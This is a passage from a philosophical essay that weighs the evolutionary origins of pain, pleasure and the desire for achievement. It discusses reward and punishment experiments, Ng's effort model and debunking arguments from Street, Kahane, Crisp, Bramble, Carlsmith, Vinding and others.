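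Gloor also argues that chronic pain is more likely than chronic bliss to persist under natural selection. An animal with arthritis or an internal parasite may suffer for a long time and still reproduce, or may have reproduced already. An animal stuck in bliss would probably stop doing what keeps it alive. This seems right if bliss makes every other feeling unimportant. But an animal that was always happy, and happier when fed, would still look for food, just as the pole-balancing program keeps working after its rewards have all become positive. Gloor's argument therefore rules out contentment that removes the reason to act, but not a generally cheerful temperament.

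In the discussion below the essay, a commenter argued that selection favours suffering because punishment often motivates animals better than reward does. Gloor answered that once an animal has learned, it avoids punishment and goes back for more reward, so it might end up with more pleasure than pain. The commenter replied that the animal would probably need reminders, and that many painful situations are unavoidable however much an animal learns.

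### Learning from reward and punishment

Experiments don't support a general rule that punishment teaches better. In *The effects of reward and punishment*, 48 people practised bouncing a ping-pong ball over three days. One group gained points, another lost points, and a control group did neither. They averaged the following numbers of bounces:

| Group | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
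| Reward | 9.0 | 19.8 | 32.1 |
| Punishment | 13.9 | 19.4 | 23.0 |
| Control | 9.0 | 14.5 | 19.8 |

Punishment worked better than reward at first but worse by the end. On the second day, both groups bounced the ball about equally often, but the reward group averaged 10.7 points and the punishment group −9.9. Their scores look like a single scale with its zero point moved by about 20 points. If so, people responded to a shift that would not change the best plan for Tomasik's simple learner.

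How well people learn from reward compared with punishment differs between tasks. In *Anatomical dissociation of intracerebral signals for reward and punishment prediction errors*, 20 patients learned to choose the more rewarding of two cues, or to avoid the more punishing one, over 24 trials. They chose correctly 71.4% of the time for reward and 71.5% for punishment, but took an average of 1,092 milliseconds to choose when avoiding punishment and 700 when seeking reward. In *Common Neural Mechanisms Underlying Reversal Learning by Reward and Punishment*, 47 people had to learn which response was correct and then relearn it when the rule was reversed. They were faster and more accurate during learning when the feedback was reward.

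*The impact of reward and punishment on skill learning* measured how well people learned a sequence of movements by comparing their reaction times on that sequence with those on random sequences. Early in training, the reward and punishment groups both knew the sequence better than the control group, and did not differ significantly from each other.

Two studies examined how people adjust their movements when what they see no longer matches what their hand is doing. *The effect of combining punishment and reward* reports that punishment sped up initial learning, while reward alone had no benefit. People who got both had an advantage throughout the feedback period. In *Pharmacological Dopamine Manipulation Does Not Alter Reward-Based Improvements in Memory Retention*, the 48 people trained with reward retained more of the adjustment than the 48 trained with punishment, whether they had taken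 a drug that increases dopamine, one that blocks it, or a placebo.

These findings suggest one benefit of having both signals, since punishment sometimes produces faster early progress and reward sometimes produces better results later. But losing points in a laboratory is very different from being burnt, and none of the experiments measured the disadvantages of having feelings or whether feelings helped our ancestors survive.

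In *Disinhibition of ventral tegmental area during initial punishment learning*, rats could press either of two levers for food, but every tenth press on one of them also shocked their feet. The rats pressed that lever less, and strongly preferred the other when they later had a free choice without shocks. This shows that pain can steer an animal away from something that also brings food, though pain may not have been necessary, since the rats might also have abandoned a lever that gave less food.

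### Separate systems for approach and avoidance

A brain cell can't fire fewer than zero times a second, so its firing rate can't represent a negative value as directly as a program can store −5. Cells could instead fire steadily and signal that something is bad by slowing down. Dopamine cells do slow down when an expected reward fails to arrive. But their resting rate is too low to drop far, and a higher one would use energy even when nothing was happening.

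Tomasik describes another solution, which Daw and colleagues proposed in 2002. They reviewed evidence that people have separate motivational systems for approach and avoidance, and built a model in which dopamine signals that things are going better than expected and serotonin signals that they are going worse. The overall signal is the dopamine signal minus the serotonin signal. This would let a brain represent both good and bad surprises without a high resting firing rate, which fits Ng's claim that signals use resources.

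The evidence for separate systems is good, but the separation doesn't seem to be complete. Recordings from the 20 patients' brains showed signals for unexpected reward and unexpected punishment in different places, but the reversal experiment found neural mechanisms common to both. The ventral tegmental area is best known for its role in reward, yet in the rat study, disrupting its normal activity while the animals were first learning about the shocks left them insensitive to punishment long afterwards. Dopamine also rises in response to some unpleasant events. Daw and colleagues can explain this if dopamine also reflects the average amount of past punishment, but we still can't simply treat dopamine as pleasure and serotonin as pain.

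Separate systems make it harder to predict what selection will do to suffering as a whole. Gloor points out that an animal with less fear may take more risks and get hurt more often, so reducing one kind of suffering could increase another. Separate systems could also explain why pleasure and pain might feel like different things rather than more and less of one thing. But an animal still has to choose between a meal and safety, so the signals must combine somewhere. Ng thinks pleasure serves as a common currency for this. If he is right, this explains how animals settle conflicts between their motives, but it doesn't make pleasure the only final value for them or for us.

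### What selection would favour in striving

Ng's model also includes effort, which makes it a simple account of why animals strive. An animal chooses how hard to try, and effort is unpleasant but improves its chance of success. A little more effort makes the animal slightly more likely to get E and avoid S, so the benefit depends on E + S. The animal should try harder until the extra unpleasantness outweighs that benefit.

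Suppose each unit of effort adds ten percentage points to the chance of success, and Y units of effort cost the animal Y²/20 in discomfort. The best amount of effort is then equal to E + S. Here are two animals for which that sum is 5:

| Animal | Enjoyment of success | Suffering of failure | Effort | Chance of success | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 4 | 1 | 5 | 50% | 0.25 |
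| Fearful | 1 | 4 | 5 | 50% | −2.75 |

The two animals try equally hard and succeed equally often, but one has a much worse life. If we saw only their behaviour, we couldn't tell which was which. Selection would favour one over the other only if its feelings took fewer resources to produce or had other effects on its survival.

By the same reasoning, we should expect success to feel good only for a while. An animal that felt permanently fulfilled after one success, and had nothing to gain from another, would stop pursuing new goals. This fits the experience of many ambitious people, but it is an inference from the model, not a finding about how their motives evolved.

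The model doesn't explain the desire for achievement. In the model, effort only makes an animal worse off, so the animal would do better to get the same meal without trying. But people who want to achieve something often turn down the easy way. A climber, for example, may climb a mountain even when a helicopter could take them to the summit. Selection could explain this only if it favoured enjoying difficult activities, or at least enjoying getting better at them.

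Ng's account of learning suggests how this might happen. Selection favours animals that can work out what to do when circumstances vary too much for fixed responses. Oystercatchers, for example, have to learn to open mussels. Slow learners often die, but those that master the skill can also use it on other shellfish. An animal that enjoyed mastering skills might practise before it was hungry and be ready when it needed food. Humans depend on learned skills far more than oystercatchers do, so they might have evolved a stronger taste for mastery. But Ng doesn't make this argument, and the oystercatcher example shows only that learning is useful, not that the birds enjoy it.

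There is better evidence that animals mind failing. Veit describes hens that became frustrated and aggressive when researchers put food under a transparent cover, and orangutans that signalled for something and grew frustrated when they didn't get it. Pigs on concrete floors keep trying to root and build nests, even though it hurts their noses. This is the closest of the three to striving for its own sake, because the pigs persist when it achieves nothing. But an urge to root is much more specific than a desire to succeed at something difficult.

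The evolutionary case for a general desire to achieve is much weaker than the case for pain. Animals that feel no pain when injured are at an obvious disadvantage, whereas the desire to achieve could be an adaptation, a by-product of the ability to learn, or something people pick up from those around them. Knowing which it is would help a polar explorer understand why the pole is so attractive, but the explorer would still have to decide whether reaching it is worth enduring the cold.

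## What evolutionary origins imply for which values to keep

The explorer might hope to use evolution to decide which value to keep. If people dread the cold, or long for the pole, only because such feelings helped their ancestors reproduce, perhaps one of these values doesn't deserve to be taken seriously. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, meaning an argument that a belief is unjustified because its origin has nothing to do with its truth.

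### The debunking argument

The origin of a belief often doesn't matter. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, mentions a theory that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if they did, Marx's critics would still have to find fault with the reasons he gave. But someone who chose a belief by tossing a coin should give it up on learning this, because the coin would have landed the same way whether or not the belief was true. Applied to final values, the argument runs:

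1. People believe that something is good or bad for its own sake because natural selection disposed them to believe it.
2. Natural selection favours beliefs about value that help creatures reproduce, whether or not those beliefs are true.
3. So the belief is unjustified, unless people have some other reason for it.

Final values are easy to challenge by pointing to their evolutionary origins, because people soon run out of other reasons for them. It is hard to give a more basic reason for thinking that agony is bad than the intuition that it is, so discrediting that intuition leaves the belief with little support. This would weaken the justification for the belief without showing that agony isn't bad, and the opposite belief may have an equally unreliable origin.

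Street (2006) supports the first premise in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* by pointing out that people in very different cultures share the judgements that selection would favour. For example, they think that survival is worth promoting and that they owe more to their own children than to strangers. A creature with the opposite values would run off cliffs and attack its young. Street thinks people inherited simpler tendencies, like a bird's urge to feed its chicks, rather than fully formed judgements, and later learned to put those tendencies into words and question them.

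Street argues against realism about value, the view that some things are good or bad independently of what anyone cares about. Realists might say that selection had no connection with truths about value, but then most of our beliefs about value are probably wrong. Or they might say that selection favoured ancestors who could detect these truths, but Street thinks this is a worse scientific explanation than the simpler one that certain tendencies helped our ancestors to reproduce. She concludes that we should give up realism, not that we know nothing about value.

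Kahane points out that debunking arguments work only if realism about value is true. If things are valuable because people care about them, there is no independent truth about value that evolution could have led us to miss. The argument therefore doesn't count against an agent that simply wants achievement and wants to avoid suffering. The agent may lose interest in the pole when it learns why it wanted to go there, but it hasn't made a mistake if it still wants to go. The argument challenges only the claim that achievement or suffering would matter whatever anyone wanted.

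### Whether impartial concern survives

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who are realists, think the argument undermines the belief that people may favour themselves and their families, but not the principle that everyone's good matters equally. Selection would have worked against that principle, since people who acted on it would have spent resources on strangers. In their view, people discovered the principle by reasoning, an ability that evolved because it solved other problems. They take this to support utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about as much welfare as possible, no matter whose it is.

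Kahane doubts that impartial concern can escape evolutionary debunking so easily if it began as concern for one's own family. He imagines a man who spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his own garden. Someone objects that his garden isn't special, and that he should count every blade of grass in the world. But if counting grass is pointless, counting more of it doesn't help. Similarly, if selection discredits our concern for relatives, it is hard to see how extending that concern to everyone could make it justified.

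Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, adds that even if the principle survives, it gives no guidance until we know what is good for people. Beliefs about pain and pleasure are the easiest to explain by selection. As Street observes, a creature that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking would have left few descendants. So if the argument works against favouring one's family, it should also work against the belief that suffering is bad, which utilitarians can hardly do without.

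De Lazari-Radek and Singer replied that if every theory of welfare is open to debunking, none is at a disadvantage. Kahane compares this to cult members who disagree about what makes their leader great. When they learn that they admire him only because someone brainwashed them, they shouldn't go back to arguing about which of his qualities is best.

Some realists answer Street by starting from the claim that pain is bad. If it is, selection gave us a true belief by making us avoid pain, though not because the belief was true. Kahane doesn't decide whether this reply begs the question, but he points out that defenders of partiality can use it too. Defenders of achievement can also use it, because if achievement is good, whatever made people want it led them towards something good.

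### Applying the argument to achievement

*Wrongness, Welfarism and Evolution* (2007) reports that Roger Crisp once used an evolutionary argument against the view that achievement itself makes a life better, as part of his case for hedonism about welfare. Crisp suggested that people value accomplishment apart from the pleasure it brings only because early societies that valued it did better than those that didn't. If so, our intuitions about the experience machine may be poor evidence that real accomplishment makes a life better.

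The same reasoning counts at least as strongly against the hedonist's own values. Biologists have a much better explanation of why animals avoid pain than of why people want to do difficult things. A hedonist who rejects achievement as a value because of its evolutionary origins should therefore be even more willing to reject the view that pain is bad.

The value of achievement is open to debunking even if its origins are obscure. If the desire to achieve is a by-product of some other trait, or spread by chance, Kahane would say this makes matters worse, since the process is even more like tossing a coin. If people learn the desire from their society, Crisp's explanation applies. The debunking would fail only if people came to value achievement in a way that was sensitive to its real value, perhaps by thinking about it.

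Kahane speculates that if we got rid of every belief that selection had influenced, we might be left with an elevated form of perfectionism, "more Nietzsche than Singer". Achievement might have a place in such a theory, while pain might not matter at all. I think most people would sooner doubt the argument than accept this, because they are more certain that agony is bad than that selection can't lead to true beliefs about value. A debunker can reply that selection would have made them feel certain whether or not agony is bad. The argument therefore ends in a standoff and gives no reason to prefer one value to the other.

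### Crisp's objection

By 2016 Crisp thought that evolutionary arguments were largely irrelevant to questions about what we should value, which fits badly with his earlier argument against accomplishment. In *Rossian Pluralism, Egoism, and Pleasure*, Crisp (2016) argues that egoism, the view that people should pursue only their own good, is no easier to debunk than impartial concern. Selection would favour caring about oneself and one's relatives, which matches neither view. Crisp asks why our ancestors would have gone through childbirth and the work of raising children if they had cared only about themselves. Both views extend a concern we naturally have, either for ourselves or for others.

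A general desire to achieve, much like impartial concern, goes beyond what natural selection would favour. Selection would favour success at finding food and attracting mates, but not obviously at proving theorems. So if going beyond our evolved tendencies makes impartial concern respectable, it should do the same for the desire to achieve.

Crisp also thinks that some beliefs can survive the discovery of their origins. If he learned that he believes 7 + 5 = 12 only because his ancestors needed to share out food, he would still believe it. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* makes the related point that if people sometimes recognise truths about value, an explanation of their beliefs about value that leaves this out will be incomplete, as would a similar explanation of mathematical beliefs.

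The comparison with arithmetic is only partly reassuring. Hunter-gatherers who got their sums wrong would have run out of food, so selection somewhat favored true beliefs about sums. We can also check sums by counting. People who disagree about whether achievement is valuable in itself can only think harder about it, and they may still disagree.

### Whether hatred of pain came first

Another way to defend the claim that suffering is bad is to question the usual evolutionary explanation of why we believe it. Bramble (2017), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments and Our Shared Hatred of Pain*, begins by asking how believing that pain is bad would help an animal. An animal that hates pain already has plenty of reason to avoid it. The belief might even do harm, if it made the animal so intent on immediate relief that it neglected its young. If selection explains the belief, it must do so indirectly,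 by explaining the hatred.

Street and Kahane take it for granted that injuries hurt, and suppose that animals evolved to hate the feeling. Bramble suggests that the hatred may have come first. The earliest animals may have felt no pain when they were injured, but hated pain whenever they did feel it. Mutations then made some of them feel pain when injured, so they avoided injury and left more descendants. In that case selection explains why injuries hurt, but not why animals hated pain. Bramble thinks they may have hated it because it really was bad, and so obviously bad that even simple creatures could tell.

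A third possibility is that the hatred and its connection with injury evolved together. Evolving one hated feeling that accompanies many dangers might be easier than evolving a separate aversion to each. Bramble admits that this possibility would debunk the belief that pain is bad, but finds it implausible, because any feeling could then have served as the hated one. Pain seems to deserve our hatred in a way that things we merely want to avoid do not.

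I don't find this convincing. Animals could easily ignore a feeling they merely preferred to be without, so we should expect selection to favour one that seems intolerable by its nature. Bramble's own account also requires simple animals to have responded to the badness of pain before this was useful to them. That is possible, but there is no independent evidence for it.

If Bramble is right, the argument applies to achievement but not to suffering. Early animals might have hated a feeling as soon as they had it, but they can't have admired difficult undertakings before they could understand what an undertaking was. Bramble's account extends more naturally to pleasure than to achievement, since he thinks evolution used pleasure to direct animals towards food.

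### A desire theory of welfare

Utilitarians could instead give up realism about welfare but keep it about morality. On this view, everyone's welfare matters equally whatever anyone thinks, but what counts as someone's welfare depends on what they want. Pain is bad for people because they want to be without it, and it would have been good for them if they had evolved to want it. The fact that selection gave them their desire to avoid pain is then no longer a problem for utilitarians, because selection shaped what is good for people and not just their beliefs about it.

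Achievement does equally well. It is good for a person who wants it, whether the desire came from genes, parents or an inspiring book. It isn't good for someone who has never wanted it, except perhaps as a means to other things, though Bradford would dispute this.

A critic might object that desire theory faces the same problem. Its claim that getting what you want is good for you is supposed to be true whatever anyone wants, so selection might have produced that belief too. Desire theorists can reply that there was little selective pressure for a general desire to have one's desires satisfied, because hunger, for example, already makes people eat without it. Selection might even have favoured wanting some desires to go unsatisfied, such as a desire for a friend's partner. This reply is plausible, but it is as speculative as the debunkers' own explanations.

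Utilitarians also have independent reasons to adopt the theory, so they need not be doing so only to escape the argument. Peter Railton thought it would be alienating to call something good for a person who could not find it at all attractive even if rational and well informed. We don't seem to think about morality this way, since a murder is wrong even if the murderer has no desire to avoid it.

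The desire theory still faces the older objection that it makes counting blades of grass good for anyone who wants to do it. But it shows that someone can accept everything Street says about evolution and keep valuing both achievement and the avoidance of suffering.

### Whether pleasure and pain have a special standing

Some hedonists think pleasure and pain are better supported than other values because we experience them directly. A person can be mistaken about having discovered a law of physics, but can hardly be mistaken about being in agony. If we know just as directly that agony is bad, the evolutionary origins of that judgment wouldn't matter, and achievement would have no comparable support.

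Carlsmith argues in *Against meta-ethical hedonism* that this conflates two meanings of "good". Pleasure certainly feels good, and perhaps nobody can be wrong about that, but the claim that pleasure is worth promoting goes further. A nihilist, who thinks that nothing matters, can agree that hot baths feel wonderful without accepting that anyone has a reason to take one.

If goodness is something beyond the facts that describe the world, then experiencing pleasure only gives us another descriptive fact. We can see that a patch of yellow is bright by looking at it, because brightness is part of how the yellow appears, but goodness of this kind isn't part of how pleasure feels. Hedonists could claim a special ability to detect goodness, but then other people could claim to detect the value of other things.

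Now suppose that goodness is an ordinary feature of the world. Sharon Hewitt Rawlette has argued that our concept of goodness comes from pleasure, so that "good" just means the special way pleasure feels. If she is right, we experience goodness directly. But that conclusion depends entirely on her claim about what the word means, and feeling pleasure can't confirm that claim.

Carlsmith illustrates the dispute with Phoebe, a physicist close to a great discovery, who has made it very clear that she doesn't want to live in an experience machine. Her neighbour Allan drugs her and puts her in one because she will have more pleasure there. Wendell, another neighbour, sees this and thinks it is wrong. He also thinks the pleasure of his bath is good. Carlsmith argues that direct experience gives Wendell no reason to trust his judgement about the bath and distrust his judgement about Phoebe.

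Wendell is mainly upset that Allan overrode Phoebe's choice, but the argument applies equally to the discovery she will never make. We can't feel the value of a discovery as we feel a toothache, but that neither counts against its value nor establishes it. Kahane similarly points out that a debunker can accept that people know exactly what their pain is like and still ask what justifies the belief that it is bad.

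Carlsmith grants that our convictions about pain are unusually strong. An agent could reasonably be more confident that agony is bad than that reaching the pole is good. But this greater confidence doesn't make suffering the only thing worth caring about.

### Whether evolution makes us overrate pain

A more modest use of evolution is to keep both values but question whether people give suffering too much weight. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Carl Shulman (2012) observes that an animal loses far more reproductive success by dying than it gains from a single mating. Suppose an animal can expect four more offspring if it survives, and each mating adds a quarter of an offspring on average. Dying now would then lose it sixteen times as many offspring as one mating would add. This could explain why the pain of a deadly injury is more intense than the pleasure of an orgasm.

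Shulman thinks this may mislead us about what is possible. Much more intense pleasures could exist, and a life that combined them with great pains might be satisfying on balance. He makes this point in passing, in the argument about ideal hardware that Knutsson criticised. Others use it to object to suffering-focused ethics, a family of views that give special importance to reducing suffering. They argue that we would give pleasure and pain equal weight if we had experienced the best possible pleasures.

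Magnus Vinding examines each step of the objection in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*. One might doubt that losses matter more than gains for reproduction, since a powerful man could have had dozens of children and gained more by his success than he would have lost by dying. Vinding doesn't rely on this reply, because having many children takes repeated effort, whereas a single death ends all further reproduction.

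He has more sympathy for the idea that people seek relief from cravings, not positive pleasure. Selection could then have made the desire to escape a predator stronger than the desire for a mate, but we could not infer from this how good pleasure can be. Some followers of Epicurus thought the best possible state is to be free of all disturbance. If they were right, no pleasure could be the counterpart of the worst pain.

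Knutsson points out that Shulman's claim about hardware concerns total amounts, not intensity. A machine designed to produce as much pleasure as possible might produce an enormous number of mild pleasures. So even if pleasure and pain took equal resources to produce, the worst pain could still be far more intense than the best pleasure.

Vinding's main reply is that equal intensity wouldn't imply equal importance. If it did, enough pleasure could justify torture. He also cites people who have experienced unusual bliss, through meditation or drugs, and still don't think that pleasure can make up for suffering. These reports are weak evidence, since other people may have had the same experiences and drawn the opposite conclusion. But they count against the idea that anyone who knew great pleasure would come to think it can make up for suffering.

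There may also be a bias in the other direction. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger thinks people have an "existence bias", which makes them do almost anything to go on living. Vinding suggests that this makes us too ready to believe the good things in life outweigh the suffering, because the alternative is so unwelcome. Both biases seem plausible, but nobody knows how large either is, so we can't subtract one from the other.

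What evolution is supposed to have exaggerated matters to the agent choosing among the four years. If evolution made pain more intense, Expedition's suffering score should stay at 6, because frostbite hurts just as much even if a differently designed animal would have felt it less. If evolution instead made people judge pain to be worse than it is, the agent might have reason to give suffering less weight. Shulman's remark about death and mating mainly supports the first possibility. Because the remark compares pain with pleasure, it doesn't settle how much achievement would make up for a given amount of pain.

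### Whether reflection should leave only one value

Evolution helps explain why people have so many values. Our ancestors couldn't work out which actions would leave them the most descendants, so they evolved separate drives for food, safety, company and status. Some monists think that whenever two of these drives conflict, we should ask which one matters more, and continue until only one is left. They believe the others were just urges that we mistook for values.

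An agent doesn't have to abandon a value because another sometimes outweighs it. A doctor with a limited supply of medicine might have to choose between bald patients and patients with hair, but she needn't conclude that only one group's happiness matters. A weighted sum of achievement and suffering can guide an agent as well as a single value can.

Eliminating values until one remains is also unreliable. Someone who first compares a modest achievement with torture may decide that achievement doesn't matter, while someone who first compares a great discovery with a headache may decide that pain doesn't. Each might then apply this conclusion to every later case. The remaining value would depend partly on the order of the examples, and it would have an evolutionary history too.

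Greenberg and Ace recommend keeping several values. The main advice of Spencer Greenberg's philosophy, Valuism, is to work out what you value for its own sake and pursue it effectively. Their essay is mostly about effective altruists who say they care only about maximising everyone's happiness and minimising everyone's suffering. Greenberg and Ace doubt that anyone's mind works like that, because people with other priorities would have outcompeted people who cared equally about everyone.

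Greenberg and Ace suggest asking whether you would let someone you love suffer terribly for a 1% chance of saving 101 strangers from the same suffering. On average this prevents 1.01 cases of suffering and allows one, so a person who cared only about total suffering would agree. Greenberg and Ace take the fact that most people wouldn't as a sign that most people have other final values. They add that people who deny those values often burn out, which Greenberg says he has seen quite a few times.

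If this is right, an agent that wants to achieve things shouldn't pretend that it cares only about suffering. But having a value isn't itself a reason to keep it. People also have evolved tendencies to favour their own group and resent rivals, and many would rather be rid of them. One commenter on the essay similarly said that people who reject objective moral truth can still distinguish values they endorse from values they merely have. The danger of burnout isn't a reason to keep achievement as a final value either, because someone who cared only about suffering could take time for their own projects in order to keep working.

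An agent's endorsement of a value is therefore a better guide to whether to keep it than the value's origin. An agent that knows where its desire for achievement may have come from can ask whether it still wants achievement for its own sake and whether it would choose to keep the desire. It can ask the same about avoiding suffering. Many people would answer yes to all of these questions, and the debunking arguments don't make that answer incoherent.

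### Removing pain and still caring about suffering

In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), David Pearce keeps the aim of avoiding suffering and proposes using biotechnology to replace pain and other suffering with different degrees of well-being. People would still feel worse when something went wrong, but even their worst feelings would be pleasant.

Tomasik made this change to the pole-balancing program when he raised all its rewards, and it need not make anyone less ambitious. Suppose an animal in Ng's model feels success as 7 and failure as 2, instead of 4 and −1. The difference is still 5, so the animal tries just as hard and succeeds just as often. Even when it fails, it ends up at 0.75 after subtracting the discomfort of its effort. Such a change may be hard to sustain, however. Ng's argument about resource use suggests that constant pleasure would use more, and Vinding warns that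 intense suffering could remain an advantage wherever beings compete.

If the change worked, Expedition might have 10 points of achievement and no suffering, and the agent would prefer it to Quiet at any weight. On Bradford's account the journey would still be an achievement, because its difficulty comes from effort, not pain. Some explorers might feel that a journey without real misery was worth less, but even if they took off several points, Expedition would still beat Quiet's 4.

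An agent that no longer felt pain could still value the absence of pain. It would lose the urge to escape a feeling it was having, but it could still refuse to have its pain restored and help others who suffered. Conversely, someone convinced that pain doesn't matter might still snatch their hand from a hot stove. An evolutionary explanation of the urge therefore doesn't tell us whether to keep the value, and Pearce's proposal makes little sense to anyone who has given that value up.
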